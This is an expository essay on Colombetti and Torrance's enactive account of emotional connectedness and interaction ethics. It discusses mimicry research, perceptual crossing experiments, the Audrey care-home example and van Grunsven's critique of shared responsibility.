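# Colombetti and Torrance on emotion, ethics and social interaction

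## How people are emotionally connected when they meet

Colombetti and Torrance's *Emotion and ethics* (2009) is a philosophical article about face-to-face encounters. In the first half, they argue that such encounters always have an emotional side, and distinguish several ways in which people feel connected. In the second half, they argue that an encounter's ethical character comes partly from the interaction itself and not only from each person's choices. They offer all this as "a first outline sketch" that supplements established ethical theories.

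Giovanna Colombetti is a philosopher of emotion. According to the University of Exeter's page *Professor Giovanna Colombetti*, she wrote her doctorate at Sussex under the philosopher Andy Clark, spent two years in Canada with Evan Thompson, whose account of empathy the article uses throughout, and joined Exeter in 2007. Steve Torrance trained in philosophy at Sussex and Oxford and taught philosophy, artificial intelligence and cognitive science for decades, mainly at Middlesex University. He has also written on machine consciousness. The article grew out of a two-day workshop in 2008 on enactive approaches to social cognition. The journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* published it in a special issue, Di Paolo's *The social and enactive mind* (2009).

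### The enactive approach

The enactive approach is the view that minds arise from the activity of living, self-maintaining bodies in their surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set it out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), where they opposed the idea that the brain works like a computer, building an inner model of the world and calculating what to do.

In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) define an autonomous system as a network of processes that produces and maintains its own identity. Each process must depend on at least one other in the network, though the network may also need outside conditions. The network must also be precarious, meaning that its processes would run down without the organisation that holds them together, even if nothing else in the physical situation changed. The standard example is a living cell, whose chemistry builds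 the membrane while the membrane keeps the chemistry from drifting apart, and neither would last long alone.

Sense-making is a living system's evaluation of its world in light of its own continuation. Because the system could cease to exist, its surroundings always matter to it. On this view, what the world is like depends partly on the body that meets it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo give the example of a sponge, which is soft to a hand that squeezes it but solid ground to an ant.

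Colombetti and Torrance stress that the whole organism does this evaluating. In their view, no part of the brain first establishes the facts and then passes them to another part that produces feelings about them. They hold that cognition and emotion are so closely integrated that any episode of one has a component of the other.

### Participatory sense-making

Much research on social understanding starts from an observer who watches another person and infers what that person wants. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this the *Rear Window* approach, after Hitchcock's film about a man spying on his neighbours, and they think it leaves out the interaction. They cite an experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen in which mothers and babies interacted over a double video link. The baby became seriously upset when the experimenters replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording of her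 from a few minutes before, which was just as expressive but didn't respond to what the baby did.

Meaning can shift in the same way between adults. De Jaegher and Di Paolo quote a conversation over a video line with a short delay. One speaker praises a presentation, hears nothing, takes the silence for disagreement and tones down the praise. The other, who may have shared the original enthusiasm, then agrees with the weaker version. Neither speaker intended this outcome, which the timing of the exchange helped to produce. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call it participatory sense-making when two or more autonomous agents coordinate to produce meaning that none of them could produce alone. Such an encounter acquires a momentum of its own, which Colombetti and Torrance call interaction-autonomy.

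The clearest demonstration comes from a deliberately simple experiment by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along a virtual tape and felt a touch whenever it crossed a fixed object, the other person's cursor, or a lure that copied the other person's movements at a constant distance. Their task was to find each other, but they could not tell cursor from lure by a single touch because the two moved identically. They succeeded because anyone who felt a touch tended to move back and forth over the spot. If the spot was a lure, the other person felt nothing and eventually moved away, whereas two people whose cursors had met both felt a touch and stayed. Their combined searching solved the task without either of them having to tell person from lure.

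De Jaegher and Di Paolo count an encounter as social only if it leaves both parties autonomous, although it may widen or narrow the scope of their autonomy. If it destroyed one party's autonomy, the other would be dealing merely with "a tool, an object, or a problem". Dancing as a couple is social because the follower actively follows the lead. A follower who gave up all autonomy would be like a doll being carried around the floor. Coercion and torture are attempts to break the other's autonomy, and De Jaegher and Di Paolo hold that the interaction stops being social if those attempts succeed.

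Colombetti and Torrance concede in a footnote that a person has several identities at once. Someone who loses a job during a conversation stops being an employee but remains a social agent who can protest. Whether an act of domination counts as social therefore depends on which identity it destroys, and they leave that to be decided case by case.

### Often or always

De Jaegher and Di Paolo remark in passing that interactions "often have an affective dimension", in that people can feel more or less connected. Colombetti and Torrance object to the word "often". They reason that if sense-making is already affective in a single organism, then each party brings an affective understanding to the meeting, and the meeting disturbs and transforms that understanding. They conclude that participatory sense-making is always affect-laden.

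The argument is valid only if "affective" keeps one meaning throughout, and it is not clear that it does. In a later essay, *The Enactive Approach To Emotions*, Colombetti explains affectivity as the basic capacity to be influenced by something that matters to us. We can have this capacity without being in any emotion or mood, and she thinks that even very simple organisms can be said to have emotions. If "affective" is taken this broadly, both the premise and the conclusion follow almost directly from the definition of a living system, but the conclusion then means little more than that things matter to people who interact.

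The word "often" qualified only the narrower claim that people feel connected, and it looks right there. De Jaegher and Di Paolo accept that some encounters leave the participants unmoved. Colombetti and Torrance state in a footnote that they use "affect" for the experienced side of emotion. But the argument from sense-making does not show that an organism to which things matter also feels something in another's presence. Someone who thinks that evaluation can happen without feeling can accept everything said about autonomy without accepting this further claim.

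This step matters because Colombetti and Torrance conclude that encounters get their ethical character from the affect that runs all through them. A weak reading of the premise would therefore leave the ethical half of the article with little support. The premise also ties caring to being alive, which affects who or what could take part in such an encounter at all. However, they have another way to support the claim that people are always emotionally connected when they meet, which is to point to a feeling that is present in every meeting.

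### Four forms of connection

Sensing-in is the immediate, involuntary perception of another body as one that feels. The term comes from the phenomenologist Edith Stein, who also spoke of "sensual empathy", and Colombetti and Torrance take it from her through Thompson. Stein's example is a hand resting on a table next to a book. We see the hand as something with sensations of its own, not just as an object with a different shape from the book. Colombetti and Torrance hold that this perception is affective both because it presents the other as a being with feelings and because it has an emotional colouring itself. It normally goes unnoticed in the background, and they take it to be part of every form of participatory sense-making.

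The experiment with the blindfolded searchers casts doubt on the claim that sensing-in occurs in every meeting. The participants could not see a body and felt only a touch on the finger that might have come from a lure. De Jaegher and Di Paolo present their success as joint sense-making that did not depend on either individual recognizing the other. The participants knew a partner was somewhere on the tape, but knowing that someone is there is not the same as perceiving a living hand. Sensing-in is more plausible as a constant of ordinary meetings between people who can see or hear each other, which are the article's subject anyway.

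Colombetti and Torrance add to sensing-in what they call affective resonance, in which people mirror and coordinate with each other smoothly and feel attuned. The paper's main example comes from the developmental psychologist Daniel Stern. A nine-month-old girl grabs a toy, lets out an exuberant "aaaah!" and looks at her mother, who answers by shimmying her upper body for about as long as the cry and with the same intensity. By matching the cry with a movement instead of imitating it, the mother shares the child's excitement and keeps the exchange going. Stern says mothers begin to respond this way when the child is about nine months old, and that their earlier responses are closer to imitation.

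Colombetti and Torrance add that feelings of connectedness are present from birth, citing a finding that newborns show distress at other infants' cries of distress but not at their own. The finding shows that newborns respond selectively, but it is harder to tell from this whether they feel connected to anyone.

People can be emotionally connected without being in harmony. Uncomfortable encounters make us especially aware of the other person's alterity, or otherness, which includes a point of view that is never fully available to us. Jean-Paul Sartre based his account of other people on shame, in which I find myself under the gaze of someone for whom I am an object. Colombetti and Torrance accept that shame reveals the other person as other, but they deny that it is pure conflict. To be ashamed before someone, I must perceive that person as another subject and share the judgement that what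 I did was shameful. They point to vicarious embarrassment (*vergüenza ajena* in Spanish), which we feel on behalf of a stranger who is making a fool of himself.

A follower of Sartre could answer that the "shared" judgement is simply the other's judgement, which I have been made to accept. Vicarious embarrassment is harder to explain away, since nobody is judging the person who feels it. The same mixture appears in antipathy, which Colombetti and Torrance describe as a dissonant kind of connectedness, because we have already sensed the feelings of the person we want to get away from. It also appears in pride, which, as David Hume noted, grows with other people's admiration.

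Finally, imaginary transposition is putting oneself in another's place to grasp what that person is experiencing. Envy involves imagining a neighbour's pleasure in owning something as well as wanting it, whereas merely wanting it would be greed. A jealous lover knows from experience what it is like to love the loved one but cannot know what happens between that person and the rival, so the lover imagines it, usually making things worse.

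Colombetti and Torrance's most developed example is a Buddhist practice for cultivating compassion. Practitioners start with the easiest case, imagining the situation of someone wretched, and then direct the same feeling toward themselves, a loved one, someone neutral and finally someone hostile. Colombetti and Torrance take this to support their view that sympathy depends on a mixture of sensing-in and imaginary transposition. But it supports only the weaker claim that imagination can produce sympathy. A successful meditation technique does not refute the philosopher Peter Goldie, whom they cite for the opposite view, that sympathy does not require any such transposition.

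### The evidence on mimicry and mirroring

Colombetti and Torrance base these descriptions on reflection and examples. For affective resonance they also draw on experiments, citing "robust evidence" that encounters involve automatic mimicry and neural mirroring.

Colombetti and Torrance's main evidence is a study by the psychologist Ulf Dimberg and colleagues, *Unconscious facial reactions to emotional facial expressions* (2000). The experimenters showed participants a happy, neutral or angry face for 30 milliseconds, too briefly for them to see it consciously, and then immediately showed a neutral face for five seconds. They recorded the electrical activity of two facial muscles, the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the corners of the mouth, and the corrugator supercilii, which draws the brows together. Happy faces increased activity in the smiling muscle, and angry faces increased activity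 in the frowning muscle.

Colombetti and Torrance mistakenly describe the negative faces as sad. The faces were angry, and the difference matters because a frown at an angry face may copy the anger but could equally express displeasure at it. The finding for angry faces has also proved less reliable than the one for happy faces. In *Do Dynamic Compared to Static Facial Expressions of Happiness and Anger Reveal Enhanced Facial Mimicry?* (2016), participants responded to happy faces with a recognisable smile pattern, but angry faces, still or moving, produced no significant response in the frowning muscle.

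More than one laboratory has found that people react to faces shown too briefly to see. The review *Facial mimicry in its social setting* (2015) cites a second experiment with the same outcome. In *Automatic mimicry reactions as related to differences in emotional empathy*, Sonnby-Borgström (2002) found that at exposures of 17 to 40 milliseconds, mimicry was stronger in people who scored high on empathy. Their facial expressions also matched the feelings they reported more closely.

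Later work has undermined the claim that emotional mimicry is automatic. In *Task-irrelevant emotional expressions are not mimicked*, Mauersberger, Blaison and Hess (2025) ran three studies with 74, 53 and 51 participants, who saw two faces in quick succession and had to classify the emotion of one of them. The first face appeared for 100 milliseconds, long enough to see. Participants evidently processed the face they were not judging, since it interfered with their responses, but they did not mimic it. In the second study they were told to attend to the first face while judging only the second, and they still did not mimic the first. In the third study they judged the first face and ignored the second, and this time they mimicked the first. The data date from 2013 and 2014 and the team had not preregistered the studies, but a preregistered experiment with 68 people supports the same conclusion.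 In *Communicative Social Intentions Modulate Emotional Mimicry Responses* (2025), participants sent a happy, neutral or angry emoji to a virtual agent, which then smiled or frowned at them, and what they had meant to communicate affected how they mimicked its expression.

This fits poorly with the article's layered account, in which automatic mimicry comes first and richer exchanges build on it. It fits the enactive approach itself much better, because if people mimic the expressions that matter to what they are doing, mimicry looks like a case of sense-making rather than a reflex that sense-making builds on.

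The evidence on neural mirroring mainly concerns disgust. Bruno Wicker and colleagues (2003) scanned people's brains while they inhaled disgusting odours and while they watched film clips of others looking disgusted. Both conditions activated the anterior insula, a region deep in the folds of the brain. Colombetti and Torrance conclude that perceiving and producing the expression "share the same neural mechanisms", and they cite a similar overlap for pain in the cingulate cortex. Overlap in a region does not establish that the mechanisms are the same, since one region can contain different mechanisms.

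In *The shared neural substrates of emotional mimicry and emotional contagion*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) pooled 16 brain-imaging articles on mimicry and 31 on emotional contagion, the "catching" of another's emotion. They found that the two overlap in some brain regions, including the cingulate gyrus, but that each also involves regions of its own. The result is seriously limited as evidence about felt connection, because they did not require the contagion studies to have asked participants what they felt. Much of what they count as contagion is therefore people looking at emotional faces.

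Colombetti and Torrance write that "we do not know" how mirroring mechanisms relate to feelings of connectedness, and that the role of these mechanisms in understanding others is highly debated. They still find it natural to treat mirroring as the bodily substrate of sensing-in. De Jaegher and Di Paolo were more skeptical two years earlier. They thought mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another act, could explain at most a single moment of recognition, and that the same recognition might occur in a well-coordinated stretch of an encounter or in a clumsy one.

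Researchers have since tried to close the gap, with mixed results. In the first experiment of *Lower empathy for face mask wearers* (2024), people reported more empathy with happy faces when they could mimic freely than when a pen blocked their facial muscles. But Fu and colleagues cite two studies that found no link between how much people mimicked and what they felt. Findings on whether blocking mimicry makes emotions harder to recognise are inconsistent, according to Woloszyn, Hohol and Winkielman (2026). In their review *First predict, then bond* (2024), Diana and Kret call the link between mimicry and affiliation "not straightforward" and propose that mimicry evolved first to help animals predict one another, with bonding as a by-product.

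The theory should make us wary of most of these experiments because they use photographs. A photograph cannot adjust to the person looking at it, so by De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition the participant is not in a social interaction. Studies with two live people are more informative. Diana and Kret report a 2010 study in which asking a participant to suppress mimicry made the interaction less smooth and less close. In a 2024 study, experimenters secretly altered how closely people's smiles matched during unscripted online conversations, which affected both romantic attraction and how the pair's voices synchronized. These results come closest to connecting mimicry with something the participants felt for each other, and neither was available when Colombetti and Torrance wrote.

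## Why an interaction can itself be good or bad

The second half of the article turns from what people feel when they meet to the ethical character of the meeting. Colombetti and Torrance do not number their steps, but the argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral thinking is cognitive and affective at once.
2. An encounter has a momentum of its own, which partly determines what each person in it does.
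3. This momentum extends to what people's actions mean, including what they mean ethically.
4. Encounters of the same kind can differ in style and feeling, and these differences matter ethically.

Colombetti and Torrance conclude that the ethical character of a situation arises at least partly from the interaction between the people in it, so we should appraise the interaction as well as the individuals.

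### Feeling and know-how

The first premise applies the enactive view of the mind to ethics. If all cognition has an affective component, then so does thinking about right and wrong. Philosophers have long argued over whether reason or feeling comes first in moral judgement. Hume and Adam Smith thought sentiment mainly drives it. In the mid-twentieth century, A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson tied moral judgement so closely to the expression of feeling that it hardly seemed to need serious study as a kind of knowledge. Much of the moral philosophy that followed reacted by stressing deliberation. Colombetti and Torrance side with Bernard Williams, who noticed that people swear much more when they appraise each other's conduct than one would expect from a textbook on moral philosophy.

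The premise that all moral thinking has an affective component does not show that feeling is a good guide to morality. By the same reasoning, arithmetic has an affective component too, and nobody concludes that feelings help us work out a sum. Colombetti and Torrance accept that we can criticise an emotion as inconsistent, based on a factual mistake or inappropriate to its object, so reason still has a large role in moral thinking.

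Colombetti and Torrance owe much of this to Varela's *Ethical Know-How* (1992), which criticised the idea that morality consists mainly in following abstract principles. Varela gave more weight to skilled, immediate responses, such as running to help at a street accident without stopping to think. They take from him the idea that ethics is largely a practical skill, exercised in concrete situations. Their article goes beyond Varela by considering how people respond to each other. A theory of the skills he describes could cover the person who runs to help without mentioning what the injured person does in return.

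### What other ethical theories leave out

Colombetti and Torrance call the main ethical theories individuocentric, meaning that they assess only single agents and their acts, duties or character. Consequentialism concerns the results an agent should bring about, duty-based ethics the rules the agent should follow, and virtue ethics the sort of person the agent should become. On each theory, the ethical life of a group is the sum of what its members ought to do or be. Colombetti and Torrance object that this ignores how people shape one another's conduct as they interact. They want to supplement the three theories, not replace them, and they doubt that only one of the theories can be correct.

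The charge fairly describes the questions that proponents of these theories usually ask, but it is less fair about what the theories allow. A consequentialist ranks states of affairs, so she can rank a world of warm and attentive relationships above a world without them. But she lacks a reason to examine the interaction before the people in it, which is the order Colombetti and Torrance recommend. They say that we ought to treat interactions as having relative autonomy, and they call this a methodological "ought".

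### Two people in a corridor

Colombetti and Torrance use "autonomy" more broadly than moral philosophers, who usually mean the capacity to govern oneself by deliberate choice. Agent-autonomy is the partly implicit, partly explicit way an individual keeps itself going in its physical and social environment. Interaction-autonomy is the momentum of the encounter itself, and the two shape each other.

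Colombetti and Torrance borrow an example from De Jaegher and Di Paolo in which two people walk towards each other in a corridor. Both step to the same side to let the other pass, then both step to the other side, and so on until something breaks the pattern. Each step is a sensible attempt to get past, but it prompts the other person's step, so together they keep blocking each other when neither wants to. The example is useful because it is so simple. In a richer encounter it would be much harder to tell the effect of the interaction from the effect of what people intended.

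Colombetti and Torrance find ethics even in how two strangers get past each other in a building when they suddenly come closer than they would like. Each assumes that the other has ordinary business there and that there is no fire or bomb scare. Neither pushes the other aside or treats the other as an attacker, and each gives the other the benefit of the doubt about motives. In doing so, they reaffirm these norms and reinterpret them for the situation.

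This shows that norms affect what happens in the corridor, but it does not establish the third premise, because the two people brought their ideas about personal space with them. For the interaction to contribute ethical meaning of its own, it has to produce something that neither person brought to it. They might catch each other's eye and laugh, making the obstruction a small act of friendliness, or one of them might sigh, making it a slight. Which of these happens plausibly often depends on timing and on who reacts first. The article asserts that meaning has its own dynamics, but the corridor example demonstrates this only for movement.

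Colombetti and Torrance also leave open how a single encounter relates to a society's wider norms. Torrance returned to the subject with the cognitive scientist Tom Froese in *An Inter-Enactive Approach to Agency* (2011). They argued that what people do in a social situation depends on the constraints of the interaction as well as on their own abilities and goals. They supported this with everyday observations and mathematical models of interacting agents. They added that the account needs to be accompanied by a theory of larger social processes, so they did not think face-to-face dynamics alone could explain norms.

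### Measuring what the interaction contributes

The best experimental support for the second premise comes from the blindfolded partners who searched for each other by touch along a virtual line. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart published the experiment in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009), and researchers now call the method perceptual crossing. Lenay and Stewart give the details in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (2012). Ten pairs took part, with the partners in separate rooms. The line was 600 pixels long with its ends joined, every object on it was 4 pixels wide, and the lure stayed 50 pixels from the partner's cursor. Participants clicked whenever they thought they had met their partner.

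| | Partner | Moving lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of touches felt | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Clicks relative to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Participants recognised the fixed object fairly well, since they seldom clicked after touching it. But they could not tell their partner from the lure, and were about equally likely to click after touching either. Most clicks were on the partner because participants touched their partner most often, as searching back and forth tended to keep them in contact. Lenay and Stewart conclude that the pair succeeded at the task although the individuals failed.

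Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what this means. Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, set out two readings. Interactionists hold that the back-and-forth is itself part of recognising the other person. Individualists reply that it only brings the partner within reach more often, and that each participant then makes a private judgement, which in this case was not very accurate. The individualists have a strong case, because if participants had clicked at random on the touches they felt, 52% of their clicks would still have landed on the partner, and they improved on this only by learning to ignore the fixed object.

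Later experiments tested whether participants could also recognise each other individually. Lenay and Stewart gave each object its own sound (a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell) and asked 20 people to say which sound belonged to their partner. By the final session, they were right in 85% of cases. But Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) pointed out in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* that a participant could have identified the partner's sound just by noticing which of the two moving sounds came up more often.

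Froese and his co-workers took away the sounds and made the task cooperative by telling 17 pairs to help each other. They allowed each person one click per one-minute trial and ran 15 trials without telling anyone how they were doing. Median accuracy was 92%. This time people could tell partner from lure. The chance of a click after a single contact was 1.17% for the partner, 0.65% for the lure and 0.20% for the fixed object. Pairs who both clicked correctly had also taken turns more, with one person moving while the other kept still.

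Participants also rated how clearly they had experienced the other's presence. In *The Feeling Is Mutual*, Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with ten new pairs, and 72% of clicks were correct. People reported a clear experience after 44% of correct clicks when their partner had also clicked correctly, after 20% of correct clicks when the partner had not, and after 16% of wrong clicks. Being right about the other person made little difference to the experience unless the other was right too. *The ECSU-PCE Dataset*, which covers another 32 pairs, also reports a successful replication of earlier findings.

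An individualist can still explain this, because a good stretch of contact gives both partners good evidence at the same moment, so both will click correctly and feel sure. The experiments show that how a person experiences someone else can depend on what the two do together, but they do not settle whether the interaction is part of the recognition or only a cause of it.

The same question arises about ethics, and the article's conclusion depends on the answer. If interactions only cause people to behave well or badly, anyone who cares about behaviour should study them, but the good and the bad still lie in what individuals do and undergo. For an interaction itself to be good or bad, some of the value has to belong to the pair. Mutual attention is a promising candidate for such a value, because one person cannot have it alone. Someone who thinks that only individuals' lives have value will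 answer that mutual attention is good because each person enjoys it or benefits from it, and the perceptual crossing experiments cannot show which view is right.

The method is also limited in a more basic way, because participants had to locate each other and, in the original task, had hardly any opportunity to treat each other well or badly. Deschamps and colleagues come a little closer to shared meaning. They asked 24 people to work out which of the objects they touched their partner could also touch, and found that awareness of the shared objects depended on how well the partners coordinated. But recognising that an object is shared is still very different from treating someone with kindness or contempt.

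Simulations also suggest that momentum alone does not make an encounter ethical. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) trained simple learning programs on the same task. Programs rewarded only for a form of curiosity did not come to favour interaction with each other, whereas programs rewarded for reciprocal behaviour such as imitation did. The resulting engagement is mutual, yet presumably neither program can be wronged. Colombetti and Torrance can account for this, since on their view ethical character also requires participants to whom the encounter matters. But their argument then depends heavily on the affective premise, which evidence about coordination cannot support.

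### Audrey and her two carers

To support the fourth premise, Colombetti and Torrance first imagine a discussion between a creationist and a Darwinist. The two may hold fast to their positions and become hostile, or they may talk cordially and question their own views. They may have come with a strategy, but the tone of the discussion is more likely to emerge as they talk.

The longer example comes from a handbook for carers by Perrin and May (2000), based on studies in British care homes. Audrey has fairly advanced dementia and can say only a few phrases. At a mealtime, a care assistant puts a bowl on Audrey's lap and spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window. Audrey's eyes move left and right in search of a face. When the food is gone, the assistant stands over her and wipes her mouth, still without looking at her.

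Later that afternoon a young punk with dyed blonde hair and a lot of earrings comes in. She is new and untrained. She sits on a low stool with her face close to Audrey's, and Audrey beams. They keep looking at each other and smiling while the young woman slowly gives Audrey sips of tea. Now and then she strokes Audrey's face, and Audrey nuzzles in for more.

Colombetti and Torrance contrast two ways of appraising each episode. A "superficial" appraisal of the first episode blames the care assistant for not thinking about what would be best for Audrey, for following bad rules, or for having a defective character. A "more considered" appraisal looks at how the two engaged with each other, and perhaps at their earlier mealtimes together. On this view, Audrey's search for contact and the assistant's avoidance of it reinforced each other, and both became less autonomous.

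On the superficial appraisal of the second episode, the young woman deserves praise for her skill and warmth, and Audrey is the lucky recipient. On the more considered appraisal, the two of them produced the joy together, because Audrey held the young woman's gaze, smiled back and asked for more.

This reading of the second episode is persuasive. Calling Audrey passive is inaccurate, and people with dementia have good reason to want others to notice what they contribute. Nel Noddings had made a similar point in *Caring* (1984), which describes caring as a relation that the person cared for helps to complete by responding. An ethical theory that looked only at the carer's conduct would probably miss that contribution.

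The first episode fits the theory much less well. The handbook says that Audrey looked for a face, but not that her looking made the assistant turn away. The assistant never looked at her and may not have noticed. Colombetti and Torrance add their own suggestion that the assistant seems bored, or is perhaps tired after a long shift. On the definition that Deschamps and colleagues quote, a social interaction is a coupling that both parties regulate, and here only Audrey was trying to interact. Like the lure on the virtual line, the assistant moved but did not respond. If the mealtime was bad because one person's inattention kept an interaction from starting, then individual appraisal explains what went wrong quite well.

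The story is a handbook anecdote, so it can illustrate the claim but not test it. The two episodes differ in the carer, the time of day and what Audrey was given, as well as in style. Perrin and May told the story to make a point about care, and Colombetti and Torrance leave open whether Perrin and May would accept their interpretation. A test would need something like the same carers feeding the same residents in different ways, with some measure of how the residents fared.

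In both episodes the warmer encounter is also the better one, which obscures how a warm encounter can still be bad. A swindler may be charming and closely attuned to an elderly victim, who enjoys the visits and helps to make them enjoyable. Judged by its style and feeling, the encounter is going well. To see what is wrong with it, we have to know what the swindler intends and what the victim stands to lose, which the older theories already cover. This is not a problem for a theory that only supplements them, but it does mean that we cannot judge the quality of an interaction just from how it feels to the people in it.

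### Two shifts, and how far they go

Colombetti and Torrance draw two lessons. The first is that we should see the ethical content of a situation as emerging "as much from the interaction" as from the participants' own decisions, and pay less attention to individual praise and blame. They think this should make us humbler. I may have to accept part ownership of what I dislike in another person's behaviour towards me, and share the credit for my own conduct when I am proud of it. The advice seems sound for a quarrel between friends, but much more troubling for someone who is being abused.

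The wording of this first shift, "as much from", is stronger than the argument supports because it suggests roughly equal shares. Colombetti and Torrance give no way of measuring the shares, and the shares look quite different in the two episodes with Audrey. Elsewhere they say that ethical character arises from the interaction "at least in part", a modest claim that is easy to accept, particularly if it means only that interactions influence how people treat each other.

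The second lesson is that participatory sense-making may always be ethical in character, so that whenever people make sense of things together they are also making values together. We tend to think instead that people mostly deal with each other in an ethically neutral way, with moral questions coming up now and then. Colombetti and Torrance call their suggestion "at best a conjecture", and the modest claim does not depend on it.

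The blindfolded search is a hard case for the conjecture. It is a standard example of participatory sense-making, but it is hard to see what is ethical about two strangers in separate rooms looking for each other's cursors. They may owe each other an honest effort, especially when they play as a team, but that obligation comes from having agreed to take part and would be the same if they never found each other. If "ethical" means only that the encounter matters to those in it, the conjecture is nearly true by definition, and we would learn little from it about how anyone should behave.

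Colombetti and Torrance do not explain what makes a meaning ethical as opposed to merely social. In *Embodied ethics*, Métais and Villalobos (2020) start from Colombetti and Torrance's work and look for an explanation in the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics has a decisive role in social life. They use his ideas of the face, otherness and responsibility to describe the nature of ethics. If they are right, the enactive approach needs ideas from outside to explain why Audrey's search for a face made a moral demand on the person holding the spoon.

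## Whether individuals can still be held responsible

Janna van Grunsven (2018), in *Enactivism, second-person engagement and personal responsibility*, argues that the care assistant who fed Audrey without looking at her did wrong and may be blamed for it. Van Grunsven accepts the enactive view of the mind and agrees that we should pay more attention to the relationships in which people act, partly because this can correct the exaggerated idea that whatever I do is mine alone. But she rejects Colombetti and Torrance's suggestion that a "more considered" view would avoid judgements of individual responsibility.

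### Blame and excuses

Van Grunsven relies on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment", which asks whether we would have to stop blaming people if earlier causes determined everything they did. Strawson starts from what he calls reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are our responses to the good or ill will others show us. We also feel guilt about our own conduct and indignation on behalf of others. Van Grunsven gives the example of a customer who resents a waiter because he seems to be ignoring her out of racism. By resenting him, she already holds him answerable for how he treats people. If she finds out that he is new and hasn't yet learned to watch the whole room, her resentment no longer makes sense.

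Some excuses, such as ignorance or being pushed, apply to a single act and leave the person answerable for whatever he does next. Others apply to the person, as with a small child or someone who is severely deranged. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. Strawson argues that no general theory could excuse everyone, because abnormality cannot be universal. He also doubts that we could give up the reactive attitudes and still have anything we would recognise as human relationships.

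The argument about abnormality is weaker than it looks, because a critic of blame can say that we excuse a child for lacking control and that adults lack it too. Strawson's point about relationships is harder to answer. He adds that if we could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose.

Van Grunsven thinks Colombetti and Torrance come close to excusing everyone, as if the discovery that people shape each other's actions had the same effect as determinism. There is a hint of this in their praise of Spinoza for building an ethics without free will. But they say they hold back from blame "not because one is denying the autonomy of the participants", but because the participants are beings with more or less autonomy. Van Grunsven quotes the sentence but stops just before those words. She also has an ellipsis where they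 say we should defocus from blame "to a greater or lesser extent". Colombetti and Torrance call the appraisal of individuals "obviously important in ethics". She acknowledges this but thinks they make no use of it.

Van Grunsven's argument is stronger when she turns to Colombetti and Torrance's example. They call it "superficial" to blame the care assistant, and they never say when blame would be right. Van Grunsven points out that an excuse, such as exhaustion, makes sense only for someone who would normally be answerable. If the care home had forced the assistant to work while burnt out, we would blame her less. If she had stopped caring about the job long ago but stayed in it, we would have reason to blame her more. Studying the interaction and its history can help us find out which is true, but we still have to judge her.

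Colombetti and Torrance also move away from blame because they think agent-autonomy is largely unreflective. Van Grunsven answers that they are assuming only a deliberating agent could be responsible, which is how the theories they reject picture agents. This objection seems right, since we blame a driver who fails to notice a cyclist, even though the driver never decided to ignore her.

### Whether Audrey and the care assistant interacted

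Van Grunsven's alternative comes partly from care ethics, which starts from the fact that people depend on each other. Virginia Held, whom she quotes, centres it on the needs of the particular people we take responsibility for. So someone can believe that relationships form people and still think that individuals have demanding responsibilities. In van Grunsven's reading, the care assistant saw a mouth to feed and a task to finish, and overlooked a person whose ability to flourish depended on her.

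Eva Kittay, another care ethicist, writes about her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. The philosopher Jeff McMahan had claimed that people with such disabilities are incapable of deep personal relationships. Kittay responds by describing two of Sesha's housemates. One wept after hearing that her father was going to die, and another howled with grief at his father's death. His mother and sister had probably left without knowing how much he had understood. Kittay concludes that we learn some things about people only by being involved with them. Involvement can also mislead, since a parent may see what she hopes to see, but Kittay's examples are enough to refute McMahan's confident claim, which he made from a distance.

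Van Grunsven finds a contradiction in how the article describes Audrey's mealtime. Colombetti and Torrance say that the care assistant treated Audrey as a "her" rather than a "you", and that "real coupling and sense-making between participants is prevented". Yet they attribute the blockage to the way the two "mutually engage with each other". If the care assistant refused to engage, the engagement wasn't mutual, and the episode wasn't participatory sense-making.

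A defender could say that van Grunsven's standard for participatory sense-making is too strict. She takes it to require that each person keep responding to the other as a "you", whereas De Jaegher and Di Paolo explicitly require only that neither person's autonomy be destroyed. Audrey remained autonomous enough to keep searching for a face, so perhaps this was a poor interaction rather than none. But even that is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that coupling was prevented.

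Lenzo (2022), in *Ethics of interaction*, considers the possibility that there was no genuine interaction between the care assistant and Audrey. The care assistant would then have no interaction to share responsibility with, so she would be fully responsible for how she treated Audrey. Lenzo doubts that this solution works in general. He also points out that a theory about interactions would then not cover cases in which one person undermines another's autonomy, which include some of the most important cases in ethics.

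### When one person has more power

Van Grunsven's most serious charge is that shared authorship could make victims co-authors of their own mistreatment. She says the proposal makes it possible to describe people with dementia, rape victims and victims of oppression as "playing their equal part in their own degradation".

When Colombetti and Torrance say that ethical content emerges as much from the interaction as from people's decisions, they are not claiming that the participants share responsibility equally. But they also say, without exception, that we may have to accept "a liberal share of co-ownership" of what we dislike in how others act. They offer no rule for dividing responsibility when one person has far more power, so van Grunsven is right that nothing in the article rules out the conclusion she fears.

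Lenzo thinks the problem comes from inferring that whoever causes something is morally responsible for it. Even if Audrey's searching eyes helped make the care assistant look away, it would not follow that Audrey was at all to blame. He also asks how anyone could hold an interaction accountable. He suggests saying only that interactions matter ethically, not that they bear responsibility. This may be all that Colombetti and Torrance meant, since "interaction-responsibility" is Lenzo's term and they speak only of an interaction's ethical qualities.

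A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake, while a moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible. Van Grunsven notes that resentment would be out of place towards someone in Audrey's condition, but that others still owe her their attention. Audrey can therefore contribute to an interaction, and have a strong claim on the person feeding her, without sharing the blame when the interaction goes badly.

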